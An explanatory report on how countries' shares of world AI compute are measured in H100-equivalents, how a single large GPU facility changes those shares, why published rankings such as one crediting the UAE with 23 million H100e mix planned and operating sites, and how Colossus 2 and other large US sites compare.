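# National shares of AI compute and the effect of single large GPU facilities

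## What counts as a country's AI compute

AI compute is the capacity of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. *AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. All other countries share the rest, and many have so little that one large new site can hold more than the whole country had before. A government can then correctly announce that national capacity has grown fivefold, even if nobody in the country can use any of the new chips. Judging such an announcement requires a common unit for adding up different kinds of chips and a rule for deciding whose chips they are.

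### Chips, clusters and data centers

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, and building or using it mainly involves multiplying and adding those numbers. AI chips do this faster than ordinary processors because they handle many more operations at once. The best-known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, named after the graphics hardware they descend from). Others include Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. At full load, one chip uses roughly a kilowatt of electricity, about as much as a running microwave oven, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

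A cluster is a set of such chips joined by a fast network so they can work on one job. A data center is the site that houses them, with its power supply and cooling. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one AI data center if they run AI hardware, share a hardware owner or an operator, and are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart). The buildings need not be networked together, so one data center can hold a single giant cluster or several separate ones. "Facility" here means the whole site.

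To train a model, a developer feeds it data and repeatedly adjusts its numbers by small amounts for weeks. Thousands of chips split the work and have to keep exchanging results, so training needs a large block of closely connected chips. Inference is the use of the finished model. One request takes far less computation than a training run, but the model produces its answer in pieces of roughly a word, each of which takes another pass through the model's numbers. Serving millions of users therefore takes many chips too, though a company can spread them over many sites. Developers also need chips for research, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* points out. Much of the hardware can do any of these jobs, so a figure for a country's compute does not show which of them the country is doing.

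### H100-equivalents

Counting chips is a poor way to compare countries, since a new chip can be several times as fast as an old one. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a chip's peak speed as a multiple of an Nvidia H100's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100, released in 2022, because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Speed is measured in operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to compute with, and 8 bits is now a common format for both training and inference.

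Nvidia's data sheet lists 3.958×10^15 such operations per second for the H100. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Most frontier training runs don't use this shortcut, so Epoch AI halves the number and defines one H100e as 1.979×10^15 operations per second. By the same method, a Google TPUv7 chip equals about 2.3 H100e, and an Amazon Trainium2 about two-thirds of one.

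A real site shows the conversion. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 1.60×10^20 8-bit operations per second:

1.60×10^20 ÷ 1.979×10^15 ≈ 81,000 H100e

The figure of 81,000 for Inner Mongolia is in H100 equivalents. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the underlying estimate is about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

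The result is also less certain than the division suggests. Huawei has published no 8-bit speed for the 910C, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) assumes that it is about twice the chip's 16-bit speed. The number of chips is also inferred. Analysts measure the cooling equipment in satellite images, work out how much heat it can remove, derive from that the electricity the computers can draw (the IT power), and calculate how many chips of the likely type would draw that much. Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If the same margin of error applied to the chip count, Horinger would have between 58,000 and 113,000 H100e.

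Developers often announce a site's power in megawatts instead, which is an imprecise guide to its compute. A facility's total power includes cooling and other overhead, and at peak it is 1.2 to 1.4 times the IT power, so a "one-gigawatt" campus may have only 710 to 830 megawatts for its computers. The compute from each megawatt of IT power also depends on the chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, Oracle's site at Abilene, Texas, has less IT power than Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana (824 megawatts compared with 1,037) but more compute (1,019,000 H100e compared with 818,000).

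### What peak speed leaves out

H100e measures only peak arithmetic speed, and its most obvious omission is memory. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes Nvidia's H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory. The two chips have the same core processor, so an H200 also counts as one H100e. But the H200 holds 141 gigabytes, compared with the H100's 80, and moves 4.8 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. This matters a lot for inference, because the chip has to fetch the model's numbers from memory repeatedly, and its arithmetic units sit idle until the numbers arrive.

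*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when the model works as an agent and each request has about 1,000 new tokens (word fragments) to process on top of a stored history of 262,000. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the capacity of the world's chips for this work grew 4.6-fold, while their peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, made up half of the peak speed and about 73% of the inference capacity, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the findings. One H100e of Blackwell can therefore do about 2.7 times as much of this work as one H100e of other chips, so a country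 with older chips has less inference capacity than its H100e total suggests.

The index is also theoretical. When Epoch AI checked it against an actual model, Kimi K3, the newest Blackwell system reached about half the calculated throughput.

Software widens the gap between a chip's rated and usable performance. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese alternatives as buggy, unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least some years. An H100e of Ascend chips is less useful to these developers than an H100e of Nvidia chips, but nobody has a good estimate of the difference.

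Networking matters mostly for training. A hundred thousand chips in one cluster can train a single large model, but if they are spread over twenty towns, they mostly cannot, or can do so only slowly. They add the same amount to the national total either way.

Usable compute also depends on utilisation, the share of peak performance that users get. Well-tuned workloads typically reach 35 to 50% of a chip's peak arithmetic rate, and poorly tuned ones can fall to 10 or 20%. A site's average power draw is typically 60 to 80% of its capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

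*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology and policy publication ChinaTalk, lists much the same defects but uses H100e anyway, for lack of a better unit. That choice seems right for estimating how a single facility changes a small country's total compute, because the change is often a factor of five or more, while the unit's defects mostly cause errors of a factor of two or three. The defects matter more when comparing two large countries with different kinds of chips.

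### Planned and operating capacity

A facility's operating capacity is the compute that is installed and running now. Its planned capacity is what the owner has promised or an analyst projects for a later date. Large sites open building by building, so the two can differ for years. Horinger's operating capacity is the 81,000 H100e given above. Epoch AI projects 141,000 for early 2028, and one unconfirmed report describes an eventual campus of up to 50 buildings. Companies do not always separate the stages when they announce a site, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) highlights this as a source of confusion. Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks likely, a standard that press releases do not have to meet.

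World totals usually count chips that manufacturers have delivered, which may sit unused for months until a building is ready. Epoch AI assumes a lag of one quarter between sale and use. Dividing the operating capacity of one country's sites by the world's delivered chips therefore slightly understates the country's share.

### Hosted, owned and available compute

Suppose a data center in country A holds 100,000 H100e. A company from country B owns the chips, and a developer from country C has rented all of them for five years. The compute could be counted as A's, B's or C's, depending on whether the count is based on location, ownership or use.

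Suppose a GPU facility is in country A, belongs to a company from country B, and is used by researchers in country C. It counts as hosted compute for A, which includes all chips physically in the country, whoever owns or uses them. It counts as owned compute for B, which includes all chips with owners from that country, wherever the chips are. It counts as available compute for C, which is what a country's own companies, researchers and government can actually use, at home or rented abroad. Country A supplies the land and electricity, and its laws apply on the site, but its own researchers cannot run anything there. A national share is one of these three quantities divided by the world total, so a percentage is ambiguous without the name of the measure.

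Governments blur the distinction when they speak of "sovereign" compute. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the word can mean compute located in the country, or compute that is also owned by someone there. Neither meaning guarantees that local users get any of it. The paper also lists the risks of relying on foreign-located or foreign-owned data centers, including espionage, sabotage, price hikes and political interference. In the example, C faces those risks because it uses all of the site's compute but has no control over the site.

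The measures also differ in how easy they are to observe. Outsiders can estimate hosted compute because buildings show up in satellite images and chips pass through customs. Measuring ownership requires company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Use is the hardest to measure because data center contracts are often secret and, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), most leading AI developers do not own the chips they run on. Epoch AI began publishing estimates of use only in September 2026, with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, and they cover five developers, too few to support a national figure for most countries.

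Estimates of China's compute depend heavily on which definition is used. ChinaTalk adds the chips inside China to those that Chinese users access remotely abroad, which is close to available compute. Epoch AI's work on chip smuggling counts only hardware that has physically moved into the country. Of the 4.6 million H100e that IFP credits to China in 2026, about 1 million is in foreign clouds, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Quoting 4.6 million as the amount inside China would therefore overstate it by more than a fifth.

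Countries' shares of hosted compute add up to 100%, as do their shares of owned compute. Their shares of available compute can add up to more, because a cloud company may offer the same chip to customers in fifty countries, and all fifty can count it until someone rents it. Measuring available compute works best where contracts reserve a known part of a site for known users.

### What one facility does to a national share

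Let N be a country's compute, W the world's, and F a new facility's, all in H100e. Before the facility opens, the country's share is N/W. Afterwards it is (N+F)/(W+F), because the new chips also add to the world total. The facility then makes up F/(N+F) of the country's compute.

The following example uses invented numbers. The world has 40 million H100e, and one facility has 250,000. We place the facility first in a small country and then in a very large one.

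| Hosted compute | Small country | Large country |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 50,000 H100e | 29,000,000 H100e |
| Share before | 0.125% | 72.5% |
| After | 300,000 H100e | 29,250,000 H100e |
| Share after | about 0.75% | about 72.7% |
| Facility as part of the national total | 83% | 0.9% |

The small country's share has grown sixfold but is still below 1%, and a press release will probably include only the first fact. The share rises by F/(W+F) × (1 − N/W), where F is the new facility's compute, and N and W are the country's and the world's compute before it was added. For any country with a small share, the second factor is almost exactly 1, so the gain in percentage points depends almost entirely on the facility's size relative to the world's compute. Here the gain is 0.62 points, whether the country started with 50,000 H100e or with none. The multiple does depend on the starting share, and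 is larger when that share is smaller.

The formula assumes that the facility's chips add to the world total. But chips are scarce, and these might otherwise have gone to another country. In that case W stays at 40 million and the share is (N+F)/W, which is again 0.75%. The distinction hardly affects the small country's share, but the other country has less compute than it would have had.

The figures so far count hosted compute. Suppose that domestic users had access to all of the country's original 50,000 H100e, and that contracts reserve 80% of the new facility for foreign users. Domestic users gain the other 20%, or 50,000 H100e, which brings the country's available compute to 100,000 H100e, about 0.25% of the world total. The facility therefore multiplies the country's hosted compute by six but only doubles its available compute.

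The country's hosted share also falls if it adds nothing while the world total grows. A doubling of the world total, which takes about nine months at the pace of the year to mid-2026, would halve the share to about 0.37%. To stay at 0.75%, the country would have to add another 300,000 H100e, more than the facility itself. The same thing can happen before a site opens. An official who adds a planned 250,000 H100e to the country's existing 50,000 and divides the sum by today's world total will promise 0.75%, but if the world total doubles during construction, the share on opening day will be about half that.

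## Estimates of each country's share

The usual estimate of the world total adds up sales of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei chips. Epoch AI puts the sum at roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Assuming a one-quarter lag between sale and use, about 16 million of those were running.

Estimates of each country's share of the world's compute commonly use one of four methods. The United States' share is 75% based on lists of known clusters, 72% based on customs data on chips, at least 71% based on chip ownership, and 43% based on data center power. China's share ranges from about 5% to 15%.

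### The world total and its growth

The sales figures are most reliable for Nvidia, which makes over 60% of the total, reports its revenue from these chips and has disclosed shipments of its recent generations. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 681,000 H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2024, with a 90% range of 580,000 to 797,000. The estimates for Amazon and Huawei are much rougher. For each of the first three quarters of 2024, Epoch AI lists 125,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, with no range, and 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, with a range it advises readers not to take too literally. The data on Chinese-made chips are therefore weak. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract retired chips, but this matters little because most of the stock is new.

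Since 2022 the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year. That average includes unusually fast growth in 2023, when the H100 became widely available. Sales in Epoch AI's table total about 91,000 H100e for the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 for the last quarter of 2023, nearly six times as much. Growth has slowed since then. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and the total stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

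Recent quarters account for most of the total. Figures from Voronoi, a data graphics site, imply that chipmakers shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, more than a fifth of all they had sold since 2022. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it reached about 41 million H100e by the end of September 2026 and will be around 52 million at the end of the year.

These rates determine how fast a country that buys nothing loses its share. If the world's stock grows by a factor *g* each year, a starting share *s* becomes *s*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. At 2.6-fold growth, 1% becomes 0.38% after one year and 0.15% after two. At 3.3-fold growth, it becomes 0.30% and then 0.09%. To hold its share, the country has to add (*g* − 1) times its existing stock every year. At 2.6-fold growth, a country with 200,000 H100e at the end of 2025, 1% of the world's stock, would need to add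 320,000 in 2026 and 832,000 in 2027.

Fast growth also makes old estimates of national shares unreliable. After a year of 2.6-fold growth, about 62% of the world's compute is less than a year old. A country that started the year with 10% of the world's compute but got 5% of the new compute would end the year with 6.9%.

### A census of known clusters

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimated national shares by adding up the peak speeds of 470 large clusters. They found clusters by searching company announcements, the Top500 list of supercomputers and records of notable AI models, then looked up each cluster's chips, owner, location and opening date. A cluster qualified if, when it opened, it was at least 1% as fast as the fastest one in the world. The United States had about 75% of the total, China had 15% and all other countries together had 10%.

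The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, which weakens its estimates of national shares. If it covers 15%, and three quarters of that is in the United States, then it locates about 11% of the world's capacity there (0.15 × 0.75). The missing 85% could be anywhere, so on this evidence alone the US share could be as low as 11% or as high as 96%. The estimate of 75% assumes that the missing clusters are distributed across countries like the known ones.

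Pilz and colleagues think the estimated shares are broadly reliable, and there is some reason to agree. The known gaps in the data partly offset each other. Google says little about its TPU clusters, which lowers the US figure. Chinese owners are also secretive, and staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026), who used the same data, treated the Chinese numbers as a lower bound. Coverage is also better for the largest training runs, as the dataset includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known ones.

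The 1% rule excludes small clusters on purpose. In March 2025 the fastest system was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with 200,000 chips of the H100 generation, so a new cluster needed about 2,000 H100s to qualify. A country with fifty new clusters of 1,000 H100s each would have had a share of zero in the census, despite having 50,000 H100e. The rule probably makes the census less accurate for small countries than for the United States.

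The result is also old, since it describes the spring of 2025. If recent growth has continued, the world's stock of AI compute has more than quadrupled since then. Epoch AI took over the list as its GPU clusters database. It last updated the database in March 2026, according to its *AI data centers*.

Epoch AI's newer census, the satellite survey that produced the figure for Horinger, covers 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the survey covered 46% of the world's operating AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. The evidence for each site can be detailed. For the buildings at Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

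This second census is better for studying single sites than for calculating national shares. Most of its entries are in the United States, where many local governments put building and air-quality permits online. To correct for this, Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States. That helps readers interested in Malaysia or France, but it means the list applies different standards to different countries. The list also misses many data centers below 100 megawatts, which could together hold a lot of compute.

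### Customs and production records

Most AI chips cross a border before they are installed. In October 2026, Epoch AI combined customs records from around the world with data on domestic production to estimate where the chips had gone. It estimated that 72% went to the United States, about 10% to China and the other 18% to the rest of the world. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* explains that the Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself.

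The main advantage of trade records is that they can include chips in tiny, unannounced clusters. This may partly explain why the rest of the world's share is 18% here but only 10% in the 2025 census. Real growth outside the two leading countries could also account for part of the difference.

Customs officers record broad categories of goods rather than AI chips specifically. The Federal Reserve staff found that much of the recent surge in AI-related trade came from equipment for making semiconductors, so a broad definition overstates the trade that directly serves frontier AI. A narrow definition understates it, because chips often travel inside other products. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, covers semiconductors of all kinds. It reports that the United States uses roughly a quarter of the world's chips,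 but that its own factories and reported chip imports account for only about half of that. The rest arrive inside products such as phones, computers and dishwashers. AI chips commonly arrive inside servers, so a count of loose chips would miss many of them.

Re-exports cause another problem. Suppose 1,000 chips go from Taiwan to Hong Kong and then to mainland China. Hong Kong is a separate customs territory, so both places record 1,000 imports, and adding up the imports gives 2,000 chips. The remedy is to calculate what each place keeps:

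chips kept = domestic production + imports − exports

Hong Kong then keeps none, and the mainland keeps 1,000.

Estimating national shares from trade records only works if both countries record the same shipments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Using China's records instead of Malaysia's moves $3.2 billion of servers from Malaysia's total to China's. This hardly affects the American share but could change Malaysia's a great deal.

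Even perfect trade records would measure only hosted compute, including chips that aren't running yet.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates ownership by assigning the chips in the same sales totals to buyers, using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. It finds that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips.

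This 71% and the 72% from the customs data measure different things and are close mostly by coincidence, so one doesn't confirm the other. The ownership figure includes chips that the hyperscalers keep in Europe, Asia and elsewhere, which the customs figure assigns to those places. The ownership figure also leaves out every other American owner, such as xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave, although most of their chips are in the United States. The share of all American owners together must therefore be above 71%, but it can't be above about 95%, since Chinese companies have the other 5%.

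Ownership matters most for determining who controls compute. A US company decides whom to serve from its data center in Malaysia, subject to its contracts and the laws of both countries. But a country whose companies own almost no AI chips may still have access to plenty of compute if it can pay and the owners are willing and allowed to rent to it.

### Data center power

The fourth approach compares countries by the power capacity of their data centers rather than by their chips. The United States has about 43% of the world total when data centers of every kind are included, far below its share on the other three measures.

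The main reason is that most kinds of data center do work that needs few or no AI chips, such as storing files, hosting websites and processing payments. In the power figure, a megawatt used for this work counts the same as a megawatt used for Nvidia's latest GPUs. If the United States has 43% of the power and 72% of the AI compute, its data centers hold about 3.4 times as much AI compute per megawatt as those in the rest of the world.

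Restricting the comparison to AI data centers would help, but the age of the chips would still distort it. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed per watt of AI supercomputers improved 1.34-fold a year, which compounds to more than fourfold over five years. A country with hardware five years older than another's can therefore use as much electricity and have about a quarter of the compute.

Power figures are more useful for identifying where existing sites and grid connections could support more AI chips. They are weak evidence of where the chips are now.

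### Why China's share varies so much

The estimates for China differ by a factor of three, and much of the difference comes from what each one includes. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies' legally acquired chips made up just over 5% of the world total. Smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s through 2025, would add about three percentage points. The total would then be between 8 and 9%, fairly close to the 10% estimated from customs and production records.

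Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk, which counts these, estimated in April 2026 that China had about 2.8 million H100e. It reached this number separately by adding up the supply of chips and by working out how much compute China's AI models would need, but it is confident only that the figure is correct to within an order of magnitude. The estimate is 14% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, or 11% of the roughly 25 million sold by the end of March 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, rented chips abroad made up about a fifth of China's compute by November.

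China's 15% share in the 2025 census doesn't fit this sequence, because it excludes chips rented abroad yet is higher than the figure that includes them. China's share may have fallen since the spring of 2025, or the census may have found a larger fraction of China's clusters than of America's. The data don't show which, so it would be a mistake to graph the 15% and the 10% together as a decline.

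The customs estimate is the best starting point for judging how a new facility affects its host country's share of compute, because it measures hosted compute, is recent, and doesn't depend on companies announcing their clusters. Estimates of ownership and available compute then have to rely on information about the particular site.

### How the UAE got 23 million H100e

The difference between planned and operating capacity can matter more than all of these distinctions. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by the data center company TRG Datacenters, puts the United Arab Emirates second with 23.1 million H100e, behind the United States with 39.7 million. China is seventh with 400,000, behind South Korea, France and India.

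According to a graphic published by Voronoi, the top ten countries "operate" clusters equal to 79 million H100s, a figure that the Croatian technology magazine Mreža repeated in *Tko predvodi utrku u AI čipovima i infrastrukturi?*. This total is about four times the roughly 20 million H100e that the whole world had bought by the end of 2025. By these numbers, the UAE alone would have had more than the whole world had bought.

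TRG Datacenters names Epoch AI's list of clusters as its main source, so it's possible to look for the missing chips there. Epoch AI lists four large entries for the UAE and marks all of them as planned:

| Entry | Planned opening | Power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US campus in Abu Dhabi, phase 2 | 2030 | 5,000 MW | 20.2 million |
| Stargate UAE, phase 2 | 2029 | 1,000 MW | 2.5 million |
| Stargate UAE, phase 1 | 2026 | 200 MW | 250,000 |
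| G42 and Microsoft data center | 2025 | 100 MW | 55,000 |
| Sum | | 6,300 MW | about 23.0 million |

TRG Datacenters lists 23.1 million H100e and 6,400 megawatts. The match on both figures leaves little doubt that the ranking added planned sites to operating ones. The small remainder may come from two more data centers in Epoch AI's notes, each with 30 megawatts and about 15,000 H100s. Adding them gives 23.1 million H100e and 6,360 megawatts, which matches the published figures after rounding.

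The sum is too high even as a forecast, because the Abu Dhabi entries overlap. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE are part of its planned 1 gigawatt, which is itself part of the 5-gigawatt campus. Adding all three gives 6.2 gigawatts for a 5-gigawatt campus. The number of chips is not known for either of the two largest entries, and Epoch AI describes their figures as very rough guesses based on the planned power and the completion date.

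TRG Datacenters' ranking credits the UAE with about 188,000 AI chips, but its compute total for the country would make each chip as fast as 123 H100s. The Nvidia chips planned for the first phase of Stargate UAE are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. The mismatch arises because the two largest plans added millions of H100e to the country's compute total but nothing to its chip count.

Without the four plans, the UAE has at most about 100,000 H100e in this dataset, or 0.5% of the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. In the ranking, it has 29% of the top ten's total. The dataset misses most of the world's clusters, so the UAE's true figure could be higher than 100,000, but it can't be anywhere near 23 million.

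Other countries' totals also depend heavily on single entries. Half of the American figure matches one entry of 20 million H100e for a Meta campus, which Epoch AI labels a rumor and marks as unlikely. Nearly all of South Korea's 5.1 million comes from one proposed 3-gigawatt site. China's share is low because little information is available about its future projects. Its 230 clusters, the most of any country, account for about 0.5% of the top ten countries' compute in the ranking, whereas it had 15% of the world's compute in the related census of operating clusters.

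The Federal Reserve staff avoided the error by charting existing and planned clusters separately. They left China out of the chart of planned clusters because they knew too little about its plans. A reader who has only a finished ranking can still check it quickly by adding up the countries' totals and comparing the sum with the number of chips sold.

### Current shares by measure

The dates in this table matter almost as much as the percentages. The last column is the share left after subtracting the United States and China.

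| Estimate | What it measures | Date | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known large clusters (Pilz and colleagues) | Hosted compute | Spring 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Customs and production records (Epoch AI) | Hosted compute | 2022 to 2026, cumulative | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Chip ownership (Epoch AI) | Owned compute | End of 2025 | more than 71% (the five hyperscalers alone have 71%) | just over 5%, without smuggled chips | less than 24% |
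| Chips in China plus chips rented abroad (ChinaTalk) | Available compute | April 2026 | no estimate | 11 to 14% | no estimate |
| Power of all data centers | Electrical capacity, for AI or anything else | Recent | about 43% | included in the last column | about 57% |

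## United States: Colossus 2 in Memphis

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is the world's largest known AI facility. Epoch AI estimates that in late November 2026 it had 1,246 megawatts of IT power and compute equivalent to 1,475,000 H100 GPUs. Few countries have that much AI compute in total, but it is only about 5% of the US total.

SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, owns Colossus 2. It grew out of xAI, which developed the Grok models and merged into SpaceX in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*.

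### From land clearing to a million H100e

Crews began clearing land beside an existing building in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reconstructs the site's later development from satellite images, visible cooling equipment and SpaceX's IPO filing. A first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips was running by October 2025. A second cluster, with 110,000 of the newer GB300 chips, was running by April 2026, and at least 220,000 more GB300s were running by mid-June. At that point, less than 16 months after clearing began, the site had 1,112,000 H100e and had cost about $36 billion.

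Colossus 2 was built quickly partly because of its power supply. The company installed natural gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, and Epoch AI thinks it may have chosen that location to get approval faster. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* reports that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing over the gas plant, alleging that the company built and ran it without the necessary permits. Mississippi's environmental regulator has separately sought about $6.1 million in fines because construction started at three sites before a stormwater permit covered them. The fines equal about 0.02% of what Colossus 2 had cost by June, so they probably won't slow developers down.

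Musk has announced two more sites in Southaven, Mississippi, with about 420,000 GB300s between them, and expects Colossus 2 to have about 1.2 million chips by the end of the year, or about 3 million H100e at roughly 2.5 H100e per chip. On December 6, Musk wrote that Colossus 2's power would roughly double within about 30 days, as Tesla Mag's *Colossus 2 doublera « d'ici 30 jours »* (2026) reports. There is reason to doubt the date, because when Musk spoke of starting up a gigawatt at Colossus 2 in January 2026, satellite images showed enough cooling for only about 350 megawatts. In August, Epoch AI projected that the site would reach only 1,824,000 H100e, and not until early 2027.

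### The next four sites

The United States also has the next four largest sites that Epoch AI tracks. Oracle's site at Abilene is the first site in Stargate, a $500 billion building programme for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Amazon built its New Carlisle site for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

| Site | Chip owner | Users | First chips running | H100e | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
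| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic and others | October 2025 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | September 2025 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | June 2025 | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | October 2025 | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | probably OpenAI and Microsoft | October 2025 | 769,000 | 636 MW |

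The ranking below first place is uncertain. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* counts all eight buildings, but as of September Oracle had confirmed the delivery of only six, which would have 764,000 H100e. It estimates the start date for the last two from how long the earlier buildings took. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes a mix of weatherproof tents, rented space and ordinary buildings, and its latest figure assumes that two gas power plants were fully running by November 30. Without that assumption, the figure is 536,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* also estimates the most recent addition at that site, using a rule of thumb for how soon a building opens after its roof is complete.

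The top-ranked facility has also changed recently. In early November, New Carlisle still ranked first by power capacity, with 1,037 megawatts to Colossus 2's 946, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

### A record that doubles every seven months

Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for compute at a single site had doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 fits that trend. Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older Memphis site, set a record of about 100,000 H100e in September 2024. Just under 27 months later, Colossus 2 has almost 15 times as much, a doubling every 6.9 months.

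The record holders between the first and last sites are less certain than the trend. In the June data, New Carlisle and Meta's Prometheus overtook each other through the first half of 2026. Epoch AI has since lowered its estimates for Prometheus, and on the newer figures it never held the record. The revision has little effect on the doubling time, which depends mostly on the first and last sites.

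Power has grown more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more calculations per watt. According to Epoch AI, the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

World compute has also grown quickly, so the largest site's share of it has risen only slightly. At the end of 2025, the largest site was New Carlisle, with 471,000 H100e, or 2.9% of the roughly 16 million then running worldwide. Colossus 2 has about 3.9% of today's total.

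The sites now under construction suggest that the record will grow more slowly. The largest planned site is Microsoft's in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, where Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects 4,528,000 H100e in the second quarter of 2028. Growth from Colossus 2 to that figure implies a doubling time of about 11 months. If the seven-month trend continued, the record would be above 8 million H100e by then. The record could grow faster than these plans suggest if companies announce larger sites or if Colossus 2's expansion is finished as fast as Musk says.

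### Share of US and world compute

There is no direct count of the world's running AI chips for late November, but the sales data allow an estimate. Eight months of 2.6-fold annual growth on the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 gives the number sold by late August, which should be running by late November:

20 million × 2.6^(8/12) ≈ 38 million H100e

1.475 million ÷ 38 million ≈ 3.9% of world compute

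If 72% of the world's 38 million H100e is in the United States, as the customs data suggest, the country hosts about 27 million, and Colossus 2 has 5.4% of that. Counting every chip sold by late November, whether running or not, raises the world total to about 48 million and lowers Colossus 2's share to 3.1% worldwide and 4.3% in the United States.

The satellite survey offers a rough check. The five sites in the table average about 1,100 H100e per megawatt of IT power. At that ratio, the 15.7 gigawatts at all 99 surveyed sites would amount to about 17 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that the survey covers 46% of the world's operating AI compute, which implies a world total of about 37 million H100e. The agreement is reassuring, but it is not independent evidence, because estimating the survey's coverage requires an estimate of the world total.

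If Colossus 2 were destroyed, the US and world totals would each fall by 1.475 million H100e, and the US share would fall from 72% to 70.9%. If its chips were moved abroad instead, the world total would stay the same and the US share would fall to 68.1%, which would still be more than six times China's share.

A site of this size would greatly increase almost any other country's share of AI compute. All countries except the United States and China together have about 18% of the total, or 6.8 million H100e. At most four of them could each have as much as Colossus 2, which would leave fewer than a million H100e for the rest.

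Planned sites can be misleading in the same way. The seven US Stargate sites are due to have enough power for about 20 million H100e, mostly by the end of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). That equals all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will reach about 350 million H100e by the time the sites are finished, and the seven together will have under 6% of it. Planned sites can also change hands without changing the national total. OpenAI dropped an expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site.

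### What a large site can train

A single site's size matters more for training than for national shares. With 16-bit numbers, an H100e can do about 10^15 operations per second. A well-run training job might get 40% of that. If one developer used all of Colossus 2 for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the training run would total

1.475 million × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 5×10^27 operations

A site the size of Horinger, with 81,000 H100e, would need about 18 times as long for the same run, or five years. No developer would wait that long, because chips and training methods would improve too much in that time. The smaller site would instead train a smaller model. It could perform about 2.8×10^26 operations in 100 days.

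Large sites are also useful for work that never becomes a finished model. According to Epoch AI, a company with 1 million H100e could do dozens of training runs at once, each on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A developer with that much compute can test many ideas in parallel and use the best ones in its next large run.

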